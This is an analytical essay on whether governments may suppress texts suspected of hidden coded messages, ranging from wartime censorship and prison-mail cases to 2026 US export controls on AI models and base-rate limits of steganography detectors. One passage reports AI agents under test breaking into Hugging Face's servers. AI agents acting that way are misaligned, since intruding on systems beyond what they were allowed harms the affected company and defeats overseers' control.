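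On 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let the president censor communications between the United States and foreign countries during the war. The next day President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship by Executive Order 8985 and gave its director power to censor international communications "in his absolute discretion". Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, took the job on condition that he answered only to Roosevelt and that censorship of the domestic press stayed voluntary.

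Price therefore ran two different systems. Censorship of messages that crossed the border was compulsory, and his examiners could open a letter, cut lines out of it or stop it. David Kahn's history of secret writing, *The Codebreakers* (1967), reports that more than 14,000 examiners handled about a million pieces of mail a day. They also monitored some 350,000 cables and telegrams and 25,000 telephone calls each week.

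Inside the country, Price relied on a voluntary code, which he first issued on 15 January 1942. It was five pages long for the press and seven for broadcasters. It listed subjects, such as troop movements, factory output, damage to American forces and the weather, that editors should not cover without approval from a responsible official. Editors applied the list themselves and could telephone Price's office at any hour with questions. He could not punish a newspaper that ignored the code, though the government could still prosecute under the Espionage Act.

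Broadcasters were less free to refuse because they needed federal licences. In early 1942 the attorney general advised Price that he had almost unlimited authority over radio. A request from an official with that much power looks close to coercion by the standard of *Bantam Books*, decided two decades later. Price did not use this authority, because he feared that a wartime takeover of radio would become a permanent government monopoly.

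The case for the code was strong, because publishing a single fact could get people killed. In June 1943 Congressman Andrew May told reporters that the Japanese were setting their depth charges to explode too near the surface. The admiral who commanded American submarines in the Pacific later blamed May for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. Nobody has been able to confirm that estimate, but it is plausible that the Japanese learned of the remark and set their charges deeper, and the public had no use for the information.

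The code also did harm, and *Secrets of Victory* (2001), by the historian Michael Sweeney, documents much of it. Until October 1943 radio stations could not mention rain, wind or even sunshine without the Weather Bureau's approval, in case enemy submarines were listening. In March 1942 tornadoes killed hundreds of people, and stations in Memphis could not discuss them. Price then changed the code to allow emergency bulletins, but his office still had to approve each one. Roosevelt used the rule about presidential movements to hide private weekends at his country house, and may have used it in the 1944 election to hide his failing health. Price wrote privately that the president had "greatly abused" the press's cooperation.

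The government also found it hard to punish a breach. On 7 June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway, and a careful reader could infer that the Americans had broken a Japanese code. The Justice Department took the case to a grand jury, but the navy would not let its experts explain the secret to the jurors, who declined to indict anyone.

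Price relaxed the code as the danger lessened and dropped most of it after Germany's surrender in May 1945. The day after Japan surrendered, he hung a sign outside his office that read "out of business". The office formally closed on 15 November.

### Measures against possible codes

Price's examiners could not check everything for hidden messages, so they banned or altered material that could easily carry them. Kahn reports that they stopped international chess games by post, since a list of moves could hide a message. They removed crosswords from letters because they had no time to solve them, and replaced loose stamps with others of the same total value in case the original stamps encoded a message. One examiner reportedly knitted a sweater from the instructions in a letter to check that they were real.

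Sweeney describes how the code asked radio stations not to play requested songs at a time the listener had specified. A spy could otherwise request a certain waltz at eight o'clock to signal to a submarine crew that a convoy had sailed. Stations also gave up lost-and-found notices and interviews with passers-by. Price later estimated that losing the interviews alone cost stations tens of millions of dollars.

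These measures treated every chess player as a possible spy, and almost all of the material was innocent. But some people did send coded letters. In February 1942 censors intercepted a letter to Buenos Aires that described a doll of a Siamese temple dancer, which had been torn in the middle and then repaired. According to the FBI's account, the doll stood for a damaged American warship. The writer was Velvalee Dickinson, who ran a doll shop in New York and had signed her customers' names to such letters. She pleaded guilty in 1944 to breaking the censorship laws and went to prison.

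Dickinson's case shows that the fear was reasonable, but it gives less support to the rules on crosswords and chess. An examiner caught her letter because it made no sense as a letter about dolls and was going to a suspicious address abroad. The rules on whole categories may have deterred other spies, but nobody can tell, because a spy who decided against using chess problems would have left no evidence.

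The rules were tolerable because they took away so little. When an examiner removed a crossword from a letter, the recipient lost a few minutes' amusement, and the rest of the letter usually still arrived. An examiner who applied the same reasoning to a 600-page technical report would have to stop the whole report, because any of its 200,000 words might be a signal.

### The Telegraph crossword alarm

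In the month before the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944, the crossword in Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had these answers:

- Utah, on 2 May, the name of a landing beach;
- Omaha, on 22 May, another beach;
- Overlord, on 27 May, the whole operation;
- Mulberry, on 30 May, the artificial harbours;
- Neptune, on 1 June, the naval assault.

The newspaper's crossword had alarmed the security services before. In August 1942, "Dieppe" appeared as an answer shortly before a disastrous Allied raid on that port, and investigators concluded that it was a coincidence. This time MI5 officers questioned the compiler, a headmaster called Leonard Dawe, and a colleague who also set puzzles, and decided that both men were innocent. The invasion went ahead, and no evidence has emerged that a German agent learned anything from the crossword.

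The answers and the questioning are well documented, although some accounts say MI5 arrested Dawe. The official explanation for the words in the grid was coincidence, but in 1984 one of Dawe's former pupils, Ronald French, said he had supplied them. Dawe used to ask boys to fill blank grids with words, for which he then wrote clues, and French said he had picked up the codenames around a nearby army camp. Richard Denham and M. J. Trow, in *Weird War Two* (2020), doubt that soldiers would have spoken the words openly or that a boy would have found them worth noting. French gave his account forty years after the event, and it rests mainly on his memory.

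The investigators could not settle the matter by arithmetic, because the odds of a coincidence depended on how often setters used such words. The paper printed 27 puzzles between 2 May and 1 June, with about 30 answers each, or about 810 in total. If each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a particular one of the five words, the chance of all five appearing was about 1 in 350,000. If setters favoured such words and the chance for each answer was 1 in 1,000, the chance of all five appearing was about 1 in 19. Both figures overstate how unlikely the coincidence was, because other codenames would have alarmed MI5 just as much.

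Even the smaller figure would be evidence only against chance. If French told the truth, the words were neither a coincidence nor a message, and an investigator who ruled out chance and concluded that Dawe was a spy would have been wrong. The authorities avoided that mistake because they had a suspect and enough time to question him, and they did not close the newspaper.

### The bin Laden tapes

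On 7 October 2001, the day the United States began bombing Afghanistan, American television showed a recorded statement by Osama bin Laden that the Qatari channel Al Jazeera had broadcast. Three days later Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, held a conference call with the heads of news at ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN and Fox. She asked them not to broadcast further recordings live and unedited. One reason she gave was that bin Laden might be using them to send coded instructions to his followers.

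All five networks agreed to review the tapes first and cut them where necessary. CNN said it would also consider guidance from the authorities in deciding what to show. Bill Carter and Felicity Barringer of the *New York Times* described the arrangement as the first time in memory that the networks had jointly agreed to limit future news coverage. The White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, then asked newspapers not to print full transcripts.

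Critics objected that a follower waiting for orders could watch Al Jazeera by satellite or find the text online, so the request would mostly affect ordinary American viewers. They also suspected that the concern about codes was a pretext. NBC's head of news, Neal Shapiro, recalled that Rice's biggest point had been about a charismatic speaker getting twenty minutes of airtime to stir up hatred. That is an objection to what bin Laden openly said, which is a much weaker justification than coded orders for a government to edit a news broadcast.

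Fleischer said he suspected a code but gave no example, and no official has publicly identified one since. Intelligence agencies might have found one and kept it secret, but the public has never seen evidence for the reason it was given.

Editing was also a doubtful remedy, because an editor who doesn't know the code can't tell what to cut. If the signal was bin Laden's appearance itself, or the watch on his wrist, a thirty-second clip would transmit it as well as the full speech.

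The request was milder than an order, and nothing public suggests that Rice threatened anyone. It is therefore a precedent for a government to ask a publisher to withhold a text because it might contain a code, but not to compel the publisher to do so.

### The legal limits on emergency measures

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state derogate, or suspend some rights, only under conditions that none of these American measures had to meet at the time:

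1. A public emergency threatens the life of the nation.
2. The state has officially proclaimed it.
3. Each measure goes no further than the situation strictly requires.
4. The measures are consistent with the state's other international obligations and don't discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion.
5. The state tells the other parties to the treaty at once which provisions it has suspended and why, and tells them again when it ends the suspension.

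A state cannot suspend some rights, such as the right to life and freedom from torture, even in an emergency. Freedom of expression is not one of these rights, so a state can suspend it in part. The UN Human Rights Committee adds in its general comment No. 29 (2001) that the measures must be temporary and that the state must justify each one, in addition to showing that there is an emergency.

Legal experts drew up the Siracusa Principles in 1984. The Principles are not legally binding, but lawyers often use them to interpret the Covenant. Under them, a threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and endanger people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of its institutions. An attack on one city's water pumps would almost certainly not qualify.

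The principles also say that a measure is not strictly required if the ordinary limits on the right would be adequate. This rules out many measures, because Article 19 already lets a government restrict a specific publication to protect national security if it can show the need. A government that derogates to stop a text is in effect admitting that it could not show that need.

The most demanding rule requires each measure to address "an actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and fear of a potential danger is not enough. A court applying it would probably have accepted Price's ban on reporting troop movements while submarines were sinking ships off the American coast. It would have had more trouble with the 2001 request because the code was conjecture, even though the attacks were real.

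Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar. It applies in "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", limits measures to what the situation strictly requires, and obliges the state to keep the Council of Europe informed. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude to decide that an emergency exists, but examines their measures more closely. After September 2001 the United Kingdom derogated to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) the court accepted that there was an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate because they applied only to foreigners, although British citizens also posed a threat.

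The court ruled similarly in a case about the press. Turkey derogated after the attempted coup of July 2016 and jailed the journalist Mehmet Hasan Altan. In 2018 the court accepted that the coup attempt had created a real emergency, but held that Turkey had still violated his freedom of expression. It wrote that an emergency must not become a pretext for limiting political debate.

The court noted in *A and Others* that it had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, although a measure's duration may count against its proportionality. A European government could therefore argue that a danger from AI with no foreseeable end is still an emergency. The UN Committee insists that measures be temporary, which leaves less room for this argument.

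### Korematsu and the cost of deference

American courts have no equivalent checklist, so much depends on how far judges trust officials who say a measure is necessary. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court trusted officials almost completely. In 1942 General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave large parts of the region. The authorities confined about 120,000 people in camps, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, who was born in Oakland, did not leave, and a federal court convicted him.

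In Korematsu v. United States (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying a military order that excluded Japanese Americans from part of California. Justice Black wrote that courts must give the "most rigid scrutiny" to restrictions on a single racial group, but he accepted the military's judgment that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

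As part of the military's case, DeWitt's official report claimed that people on the coast had been sending radio and light signals to Japanese submarines. The Federal Communications Commission had investigated such reports and found nothing to support the claim, and the FBI had no evidence for it either. Two Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to tell the Supreme Court that the department had contrary information, but their superiors weakened the wording until it no longer said this.

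The legal historian Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the documents in the early 1980s. In 1984 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel cancelled Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence from the courts. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each surviving detainee $20,000. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". In the same opinion he upheld a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, largely in deference to the president's view of national security. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, accused the majority of repeating the logic of *Korematsu*.

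*Korematsu* was about locking people up because of their ancestry, which is far worse than delaying a document's publication. It is still the best American evidence on judicial deference to claims of necessity, because the government's records eventually became public. The judges could not discover the mistake because the officials who claimed necessity also controlled the evidence against it. No one corrected the conviction for forty years, long after the camps had closed. An official who tells a court that an AI-written text contains a signal to saboteurs, and that the proof is secret, is asking the court for the same trust.

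### The export controls of June 2026

The US government's most drastic measure against an AI company so far is the order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a method of bypassing a safeguard. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a later lawsuit over the government's AI rules.

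News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Lutnick as requiring a licence "until further notice". The rule covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic did not try to sort its users by nationality. Americans therefore lost access too.

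The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security thought the likeliest source was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* shows from its text that Lutnick had used a private notice of this kind but had cited two other provisions:

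- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela;
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Danes, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The objection in *A and Others* also applies, because if the safeguard was easy to bypass, Americans could bypass it too. Lutnick would have a better answer than Britain had if he was worried about foreign armies in particular, but then he could have limited the order to those armies' countries.

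The more basic doubt, which export-control experts raised, is whether remote use counts as an export at all. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner is an export, even inside the United States. But a Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the department had classed as a service outside the export rules. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

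Lutnick lifted the restriction after 18 days. On 18 June members of Congress asked him about what they called a significant new application of export powers, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his 30 June letter removing the licence requirement for both models.

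Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review beforehand and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why controlling a model differs from controlling a text

Lutnick's order restricted access to two models. Like any limit on access, it did not apply to existing texts, so it is weak authority for stopping a publication, even if it was lawful.

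Export law treats AI-generated text differently from the system that writes it. The regulations generally exempt information and software that the owner has made public, and the statute behind many American sanctions bars controls on "informational materials". *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces both exceptions to First Amendment values. Legion Legaltech argues that Fable and its output are themselves informational materials. That argument seems much stronger for an essay Fable has written than for Fable itself.

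The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual output might count as controlled "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop something that the export rules already cover, such as a weapon component. On this theory, a government could require a licence before a developer sent that output to a foreign user. But the government would have to identify the output and the controlled item, which Lutnick did not do in his letter. The exemption for published information would also still apply, so the theory supports restrictions on private replies better than restrictions on public posts.

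The evidence also differs in kind. A judge can read thirty pages about water pumps and hear from engineers whether the commands work. A model's danger lies in texts it has not yet written, for users nobody has identified, so officials can only estimate it by testing. Because there is nothing to read in advance, a government has a reason to act earlier against a model than against a text. But a finding that a model is dangerous does not show whether a particular essay it produced is dangerous, since a model such as Mythos 5 can presumably also write harmless text.

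### The pre-release review framework

The government was meanwhile building a more lasting arrangement. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an order on AI security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers would let the government determine whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. They would give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before anyone else got it. Selected "trusted partners" could also have it early.

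Trump's executive order states that its framework does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for publishing or releasing AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise finds that public release does not depend on government approval. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) disagrees, and describes the executive branch as now choosing which companies can release their products.

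The lawyers are right about the wording, but the nonprofit's suspicion is reasonable because every developer knew what had happened to Anthropic in June. Radio stations in 1942 had a similar reason to cooperate with Price.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said its AI framework was complete but declined to describe it, adding that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Groups as far apart as Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

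Protect Democracy had asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index:

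| Record | Pages | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The government withheld the framework partly under the Act's exemption for national-security secrets, which covers only properly classified information. But in August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. He may have been wrong, or someone may have classified it afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed.

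The index also shows that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling companies which partners could have early access. Either they were working from an earlier version or they began approving partners before they had finished writing the rules.

The framework, like the June order, concerns models. But a government that reviews models before release could easily ask for changes in what they will write, and nobody outside could tell. Every station could get Price's seven pages for broadcasters, and a listener who wondered why stations did not mention the rain could find out. The seven pages of 2026 may be just as sensible, but nobody outside the arrangement can check them.

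### Would open-ended AI risk qualify?

The emergency measures that look best in hindsight each had some of these features, but none had all of them: a known enemy, a known communication channel, narrow restrictions, an end date, and review by someone outside the agency.

| Measure | Enemy and channel | Scope | End | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and cable censorship | Axis powers; messages crossing the border | Any suspicious item | End of the war | Very little |
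| Press code | Axis powers; newspapers and radio | A published list of subjects | Relaxed in 1943, closed in 1945 | Editors made the decisions |
| Request of 2001 | Al-Qaeda; television, with Al Jazeera still available | Unedited tapes | None stated | Editors agreed, but could not test the claim |
| Order of June 2026 | Foreign military intelligence; online access | Two entire models | "Until further notice" (18 days in fact) | None beforehand; Congress and a lawsuit afterwards |
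| Framework of 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A records lawsuit |

Mail censorship had weak outside checks, but people still generally accepted it, probably because it had a clear endpoint and didn't restrict domestic debate. Roosevelt's weekends show that even a good rule can be misused when the person it benefits also controls it.

A government that declared advanced AI itself the emergency, and held back AI-generated text until the danger passed, would struggle to name an enemy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes Executive Order 14409 as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". An attack vector is a means of attack, which a foreign army, a criminal or a teenager might use. Price could justify silence about the weather because submarines near the coast needed forecasts, but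 if the enemy could be anybody, almost any text would be useful to the enemy.

Officials would also find it hard to say when the danger had passed. Japan's surrender marked a clear end to the wartime emergency, but an AI emergency would have no comparable event, and each new model would give officials another reason to continue. They could end the emergency only if they were confident about systems that no one has built yet.

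If the danger from AI is permanent and growing, that is a good argument for preparing early, but not for emergency powers in particular. Someone who takes AI risk seriously might object that such a danger is worse than a war, and that requiring an imminent attack may allow action only when it is too late. The European Court's readiness to accept a long emergency gives this objection some legal support. But a legislature that has years to prepare also has time to pass an ordinary statute with published criteria and appeals, and derogation exists for governments that can't wait for one.

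A particular AI incident can be an emergency with an identifiable attacker and channel, as happened in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI planned to restrict internet access, isolate test environments and monitor more closely. None of these remedies required suppressing a publication. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside organisations had published long analyses of what went wrong, which other developers could use to protect themselves.

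A restriction on the thirty disputed pages about the water utilities would fit the emergency precedents even better. It would apply to one publication, cover 5% of it, and end when engineers have repaired the pumps, and a judge could review the evidence. Only the enemy is vaguely defined. But a government that can show all this can meet the ordinary rules on restricting a text, so it does not need to invoke an emergency.

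If a restriction has no natural end date, the government could set one, for example by making every restriction lapse after ninety days unless officials renew it. This is much better than restricting publication "until further notice", but renewal easily becomes a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. An expiry date protects publishers only if someone other than the official who imposed the restriction sees the evidence and then decides whether to extend it.

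## Suspected coded messages as a ground for restriction

Officials sometimes want to stop a text whose visible words are true and harmless because they suspect that someone will find a second message in it. This suspicion is hard to prove. A judge can read the disputed passages when the objection is to a text's visible content, but an official who merely suspects a code can show her only the innocent text. American judges have still accepted such suspicions in cases about people in custody, sometimes on very little evidence.

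### Letters from prison

In *Procunier v. Martinez* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's prison mail rules. The rules let staff reject letters in which inmates "unduly complain" or "magnify grievances", and one mailroom sergeant testified that he would reject any letter belittling the staff or the judicial system. The Court held that officials may censor prisoners' personal letters only to protect security, order or rehabilitation, and only as far as that protection requires. Justice Powell wrote that staff could, for example, stop letters about escape plans, and that they "may properly refuse to transmit encoded messages".

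That sentence is weak authority. Nobody in the case had sent a coded letter, so Powell was only illustrating his rule. He also seems to have had visible codes in mind, because a footnote quotes the federal prison service's policy of rejecting letters with "codes or other obvious attempts to circumvent these regulations". A message hidden by steganography would not be obvious to a mailroom clerk.

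The federal policy was more careful about foreign languages. Before rejecting a letter they could not read, staff were to consider facts outside the letter, namely how sophisticated a criminal the inmate was and how he knew the recipient.

Hidden codes mattered more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Safley* (1987). Missouri let inmates write to inmates at other prisons if they were close relatives or were discussing legal matters. Other letters needed staff approval, and a trial judge found that one prison, Renz, in practice refused them all. The inmates suggested that staff could read the mail instead of banning it. The Court rejected this by five votes to four, partly because there was too much mail to read and partly because prisoners "could easily write in jargon or codes". It required only that the rule be reasonably related to a legitimate prison interest, a much milder test than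 Powell's.

Justice Powell would have let prison staff stop a letter because it was in code, but after *Turner* they could stop letters because they could not tell whether any were in code. That argument has no obvious limit, since it gets stronger as the evidence gets weaker. Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that no witness at the trial had mentioned secret codes. The majority had taken the idea from a study of gangs in federal prisons and a brief by the state of Texas. The superintendent of Renz had found no letters between gang members coming into his prison, and he conceded that he could read the mail of inmates he suspected.

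The majority relied on the fact that the ban affected only a small class of correspondents, all of them prisoners, and left inmates at Renz free to write to everyone else. A restriction on publication would almost never be so limited. Two years later, in *Thornburgh v. Abbott*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited Powell's stricter test to prisoners' outgoing personal mail and applied the milder one to publications that prisoners receive. So even for prisoners, American law protects letters going out to the public more than publications coming in.

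### The Moussaoui filings

*United States v. Moussaoui*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, raised the same problem. Zacarias Moussaoui, charged with conspiring to commit acts of terrorism, represented himself and filed handwritten motions full of insults and pledges of allegiance to Osama bin Laden. In June 2002, Judge Leonie Brinkema found no legitimate reason to seal or redact the motions he had filed so far, and released them all (Brinkema 2002). She gave the government until 4 p.m. on the next working day to object to each new motion.

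In August the government asked Brinkema to keep Moussaoui's motions secret because it believed he might be using them to send messages to "coconspirators or sympathizers" or to make "public political statements". Political statements are not a security concern. But at a closed hearing Moussaoui admitted that the government's proposal would hinder his efforts to send messages to his "people", and on 29 August Brinkema sealed seventeen motions and any future ones that contained threats, slurs, calls to action or irrelevant language. She reasoned that his rhetoric would be unacceptable from any lawyer and that he was trying to get around the special rules limiting his contact with the outside world. Neither reason depends on a code, since an open call to action in a public court file would have reached his "people" just as well.

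Coded messages were explicitly mentioned a month later. Eight media organisations had challenged the blanket seal on Moussaoui's pleadings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge removes sealing order on all Moussaoui pleadings* (2002). The government answered that sealing everything was the least restrictive way to prevent him from sending coded messages. On 27 September the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected that argument and gave the government ten days to examine each motion and propose redactions, with a brief written explanation. If the government did nothing, the whole motion would become public.

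The procedure had a serious weakness, though, because the people who asked for a redaction were also the only people who could say whether it was necessary. Brinkema wrote that her court was "not qualified" to determine whether Moussaoui was sending messages, and that she would defer to the intelligence agencies unless she had a compelling reason not to. Still, in October she accepted their redactions to three motions but told them to explain why they wanted all of another one sealed.

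Some of the redacted passages apparently quoted or mentioned the Quran. Fox News' *Moussaoui* reports that Brinkema explained that they could have contained coded messages, and that Moussaoui demanded an apology to Muslims. An analyst without a key would understandably pick out scripture, since two conspirators who both knew a verse by heart could agree on it in advance. But a devout Muslim with no coded message to send would quote the same verses.

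Prosecutors have raised the same suspicion about witnesses as about documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fights Bid by Moussaoui to Meet Suspects*, they argued that if other alleged terrorists testified in Moussaoui's defence, al-Qaeda's operatives could use the trial to send each other coded messages. On that reasoning, a defendant could lose evidence that might help acquit him even though nobody had found a code.

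### The Guantánamo poems

Detainees at the American military prison in Guantánamo Bay sent poems to their volunteer lawyers, who could not show them to anyone until a Pentagon team had cleared them. *Poems from Guantanamo* (Falkoff, 2007) reports that the team cleared 22 poems for a book and kept hundreds secret. The team released most of the 22 only in English translation, because it considered the Arabic and Pashto originals a greater risk.

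The Pentagon said that poetry "presents a special risk" because of its "content and format". This is vaguer than the common claim that it suppressed the poems as possible coded messages. Falkoff, who represented seventeen of the detainees, writes that the risk "appears to be" coded messages. His interpretation is probably correct, because ABA Journal's *Gitmo Detainees Turn Poetic*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, also attributes the worry about codes to the military, and "format" is hard to explain in any other way.

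The Pentagon may have had other motives. Its spokesman Jeffrey Gordon objected to what the poems openly said, calling them a tool in the detainees' "battle of ideas" against Western democracies. Falkoff says the reviewers cleared the earliest poems and became strict only after they learned of the planned book. He was an advocate for the detainees, so his account deserves some caution, but the Pentagon's record does not inspire much confidence either. He reports that the same team at first suppressed the lawyers' notes about mistreatment and relented only when the lawyers threatened to sue.

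*Inside the wire* (Lea, 2007) quotes a memo of September 2006 in which the review team admitted that it lacked the "requisite subject matter expertise" to judge poems and concluded that they should remain "presumptively classified". Brinkema had also admitted that she could not recognise a code, but the motions before her became public after ten days unless someone gave a reason to redact them. The poems stayed secret unless someone could show that they were safe, even though the reviewers had said they were not able to judge this.

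Poetry is particularly ill-suited to that rule because poets put second meanings into their work on purpose. Moazzam Begg, who spent three years in American detention before his release without charge, told Lea that he wrote verse for his family in order "to say it without saying it". He expected the censor to read it and wanted his interrogators to understand that he thought the process was a farce. A reviewer looking for hidden meaning in Begg's poems would have found some, though none that threatened anyone.

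### Why custody matters

These cases are weak precedents for stopping a free person from publishing. A prison already reads and limits its inmates' mail, so a rule against codes takes away relatively little. The rule can also work, because an inmate whose letter staff refuse can't simply post the same message online. If officials stop a free person's article, she or her accomplices have many other ways to send a signal.

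Officials also have a prisoner's record, know his associates, and can often name the person who would act on a message. In Moussaoui's case, they had his statement that he wanted to reach his "people". With an anonymous essay on a public website, they might not know who is supposed to be signalling or to whom.

Banning a public text also affects far more innocent readers than censoring a prisoner's letters, because it affects every potential reader. In *Procunier*, Powell relied on the rights of people outside prison, such as a wife who could not read everything her husband wanted to tell her. He left open whether the same reasoning would apply to mass mailings. A government that banned a public text because of what it might say would normally face strict scrutiny. Secrecy also isn't suspicious in itself outside prison, since people send encrypted messages whenever they use a bank's website.

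The American request to television networks in 2001 did involve a free sender and a general audience, but it was only a request.

### What a positive test proves

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for hidden messages in AI-generated text. All the figures in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. One text in 10,000 carries a harmful message. The program flags 90% of those texts, and it also flags 1% of innocent ones. An official who hears that the program is "90% accurate" may assume that a flagged text is probably guilty. Here is what happens to a million texts:

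| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a harmful message | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged texts (about 0.9%) contain a coded message. A government that banned all the flagged texts would suppress about 111 texts without a coded message for every text that contains one.

A flag from the program is some evidence of a coded message, since it raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. But coded messages are so rare to begin with that a flagged text still almost certainly doesn't contain one. For a flagged text to be as likely as not to contain a coded message, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 of the texts that don't.

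A second program would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Of the texts the first program flagged, it would then flag 81 of the 90 that contain coded messages and about 100 of the 9,999 that don't, so a text flagged by both would have about a 45% chance of containing one. In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap, since an experimental poem that triggers a false alarm in one program is likely to trigger one in the other.

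Information about the sender makes a bigger difference. Suppose investigators look only at texts by people with proven ties to a group that uses codes, and one in ten of those texts carries a message. Of 1,000 such texts, the same program would flag 90 that carry a message and 9 that don't, so 91% of the flagged texts would carry one. This is the best defence of what the courts did in Moussaoui's case. The suspicion was reasonable because of who he was, and would have been unreasonable if a random litigant had filed an identical motion.

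Even if only 0.9% of flagged texts contain a harmful message, the possibility that one could trigger a massacre is a fair argument for doing something. If an editor could make a flagged text safe in an hour for $50, treating all 10,089 would cost about $504,000, or $5,600 for each harmful message, which would be cheap. But the argument holds only if the measure is mild. It also relies on the estimate that 1 in 10,000 texts contains a harmful message, and an official who has never found such a message in an AI-generated text has no basis for that number. The true figure could be one in a billion, and then virtually every flag would be a mistake.

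The 90% would also be hard to establish. To measure it, the company needs texts that it knows contain messages. It can make these only with methods its engineers have thought of, and the program may do much worse against other methods.

Human analysts can produce false alarms by trying many ways of decoding a text. If an analyst tries 5,000 methods on an innocent text, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up an alarming word by accident, she should expect to find five such words. An alarming word would be much stronger evidence of a coded message if she had the decoding rule before she saw the text, for instance because police had found it in a suspect's notebook.

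### When nothing in the text can settle the question

The program in the example can detect messages because hiding them leaves traces. Someone who hides a message well leaves fewer. The limit is perfect hiding, where texts that carry a message have exactly the same statistical pattern as texts that do not. The general rule for updating a probability shows what follows:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this text if there is a message ÷ chance of this text if there is none)

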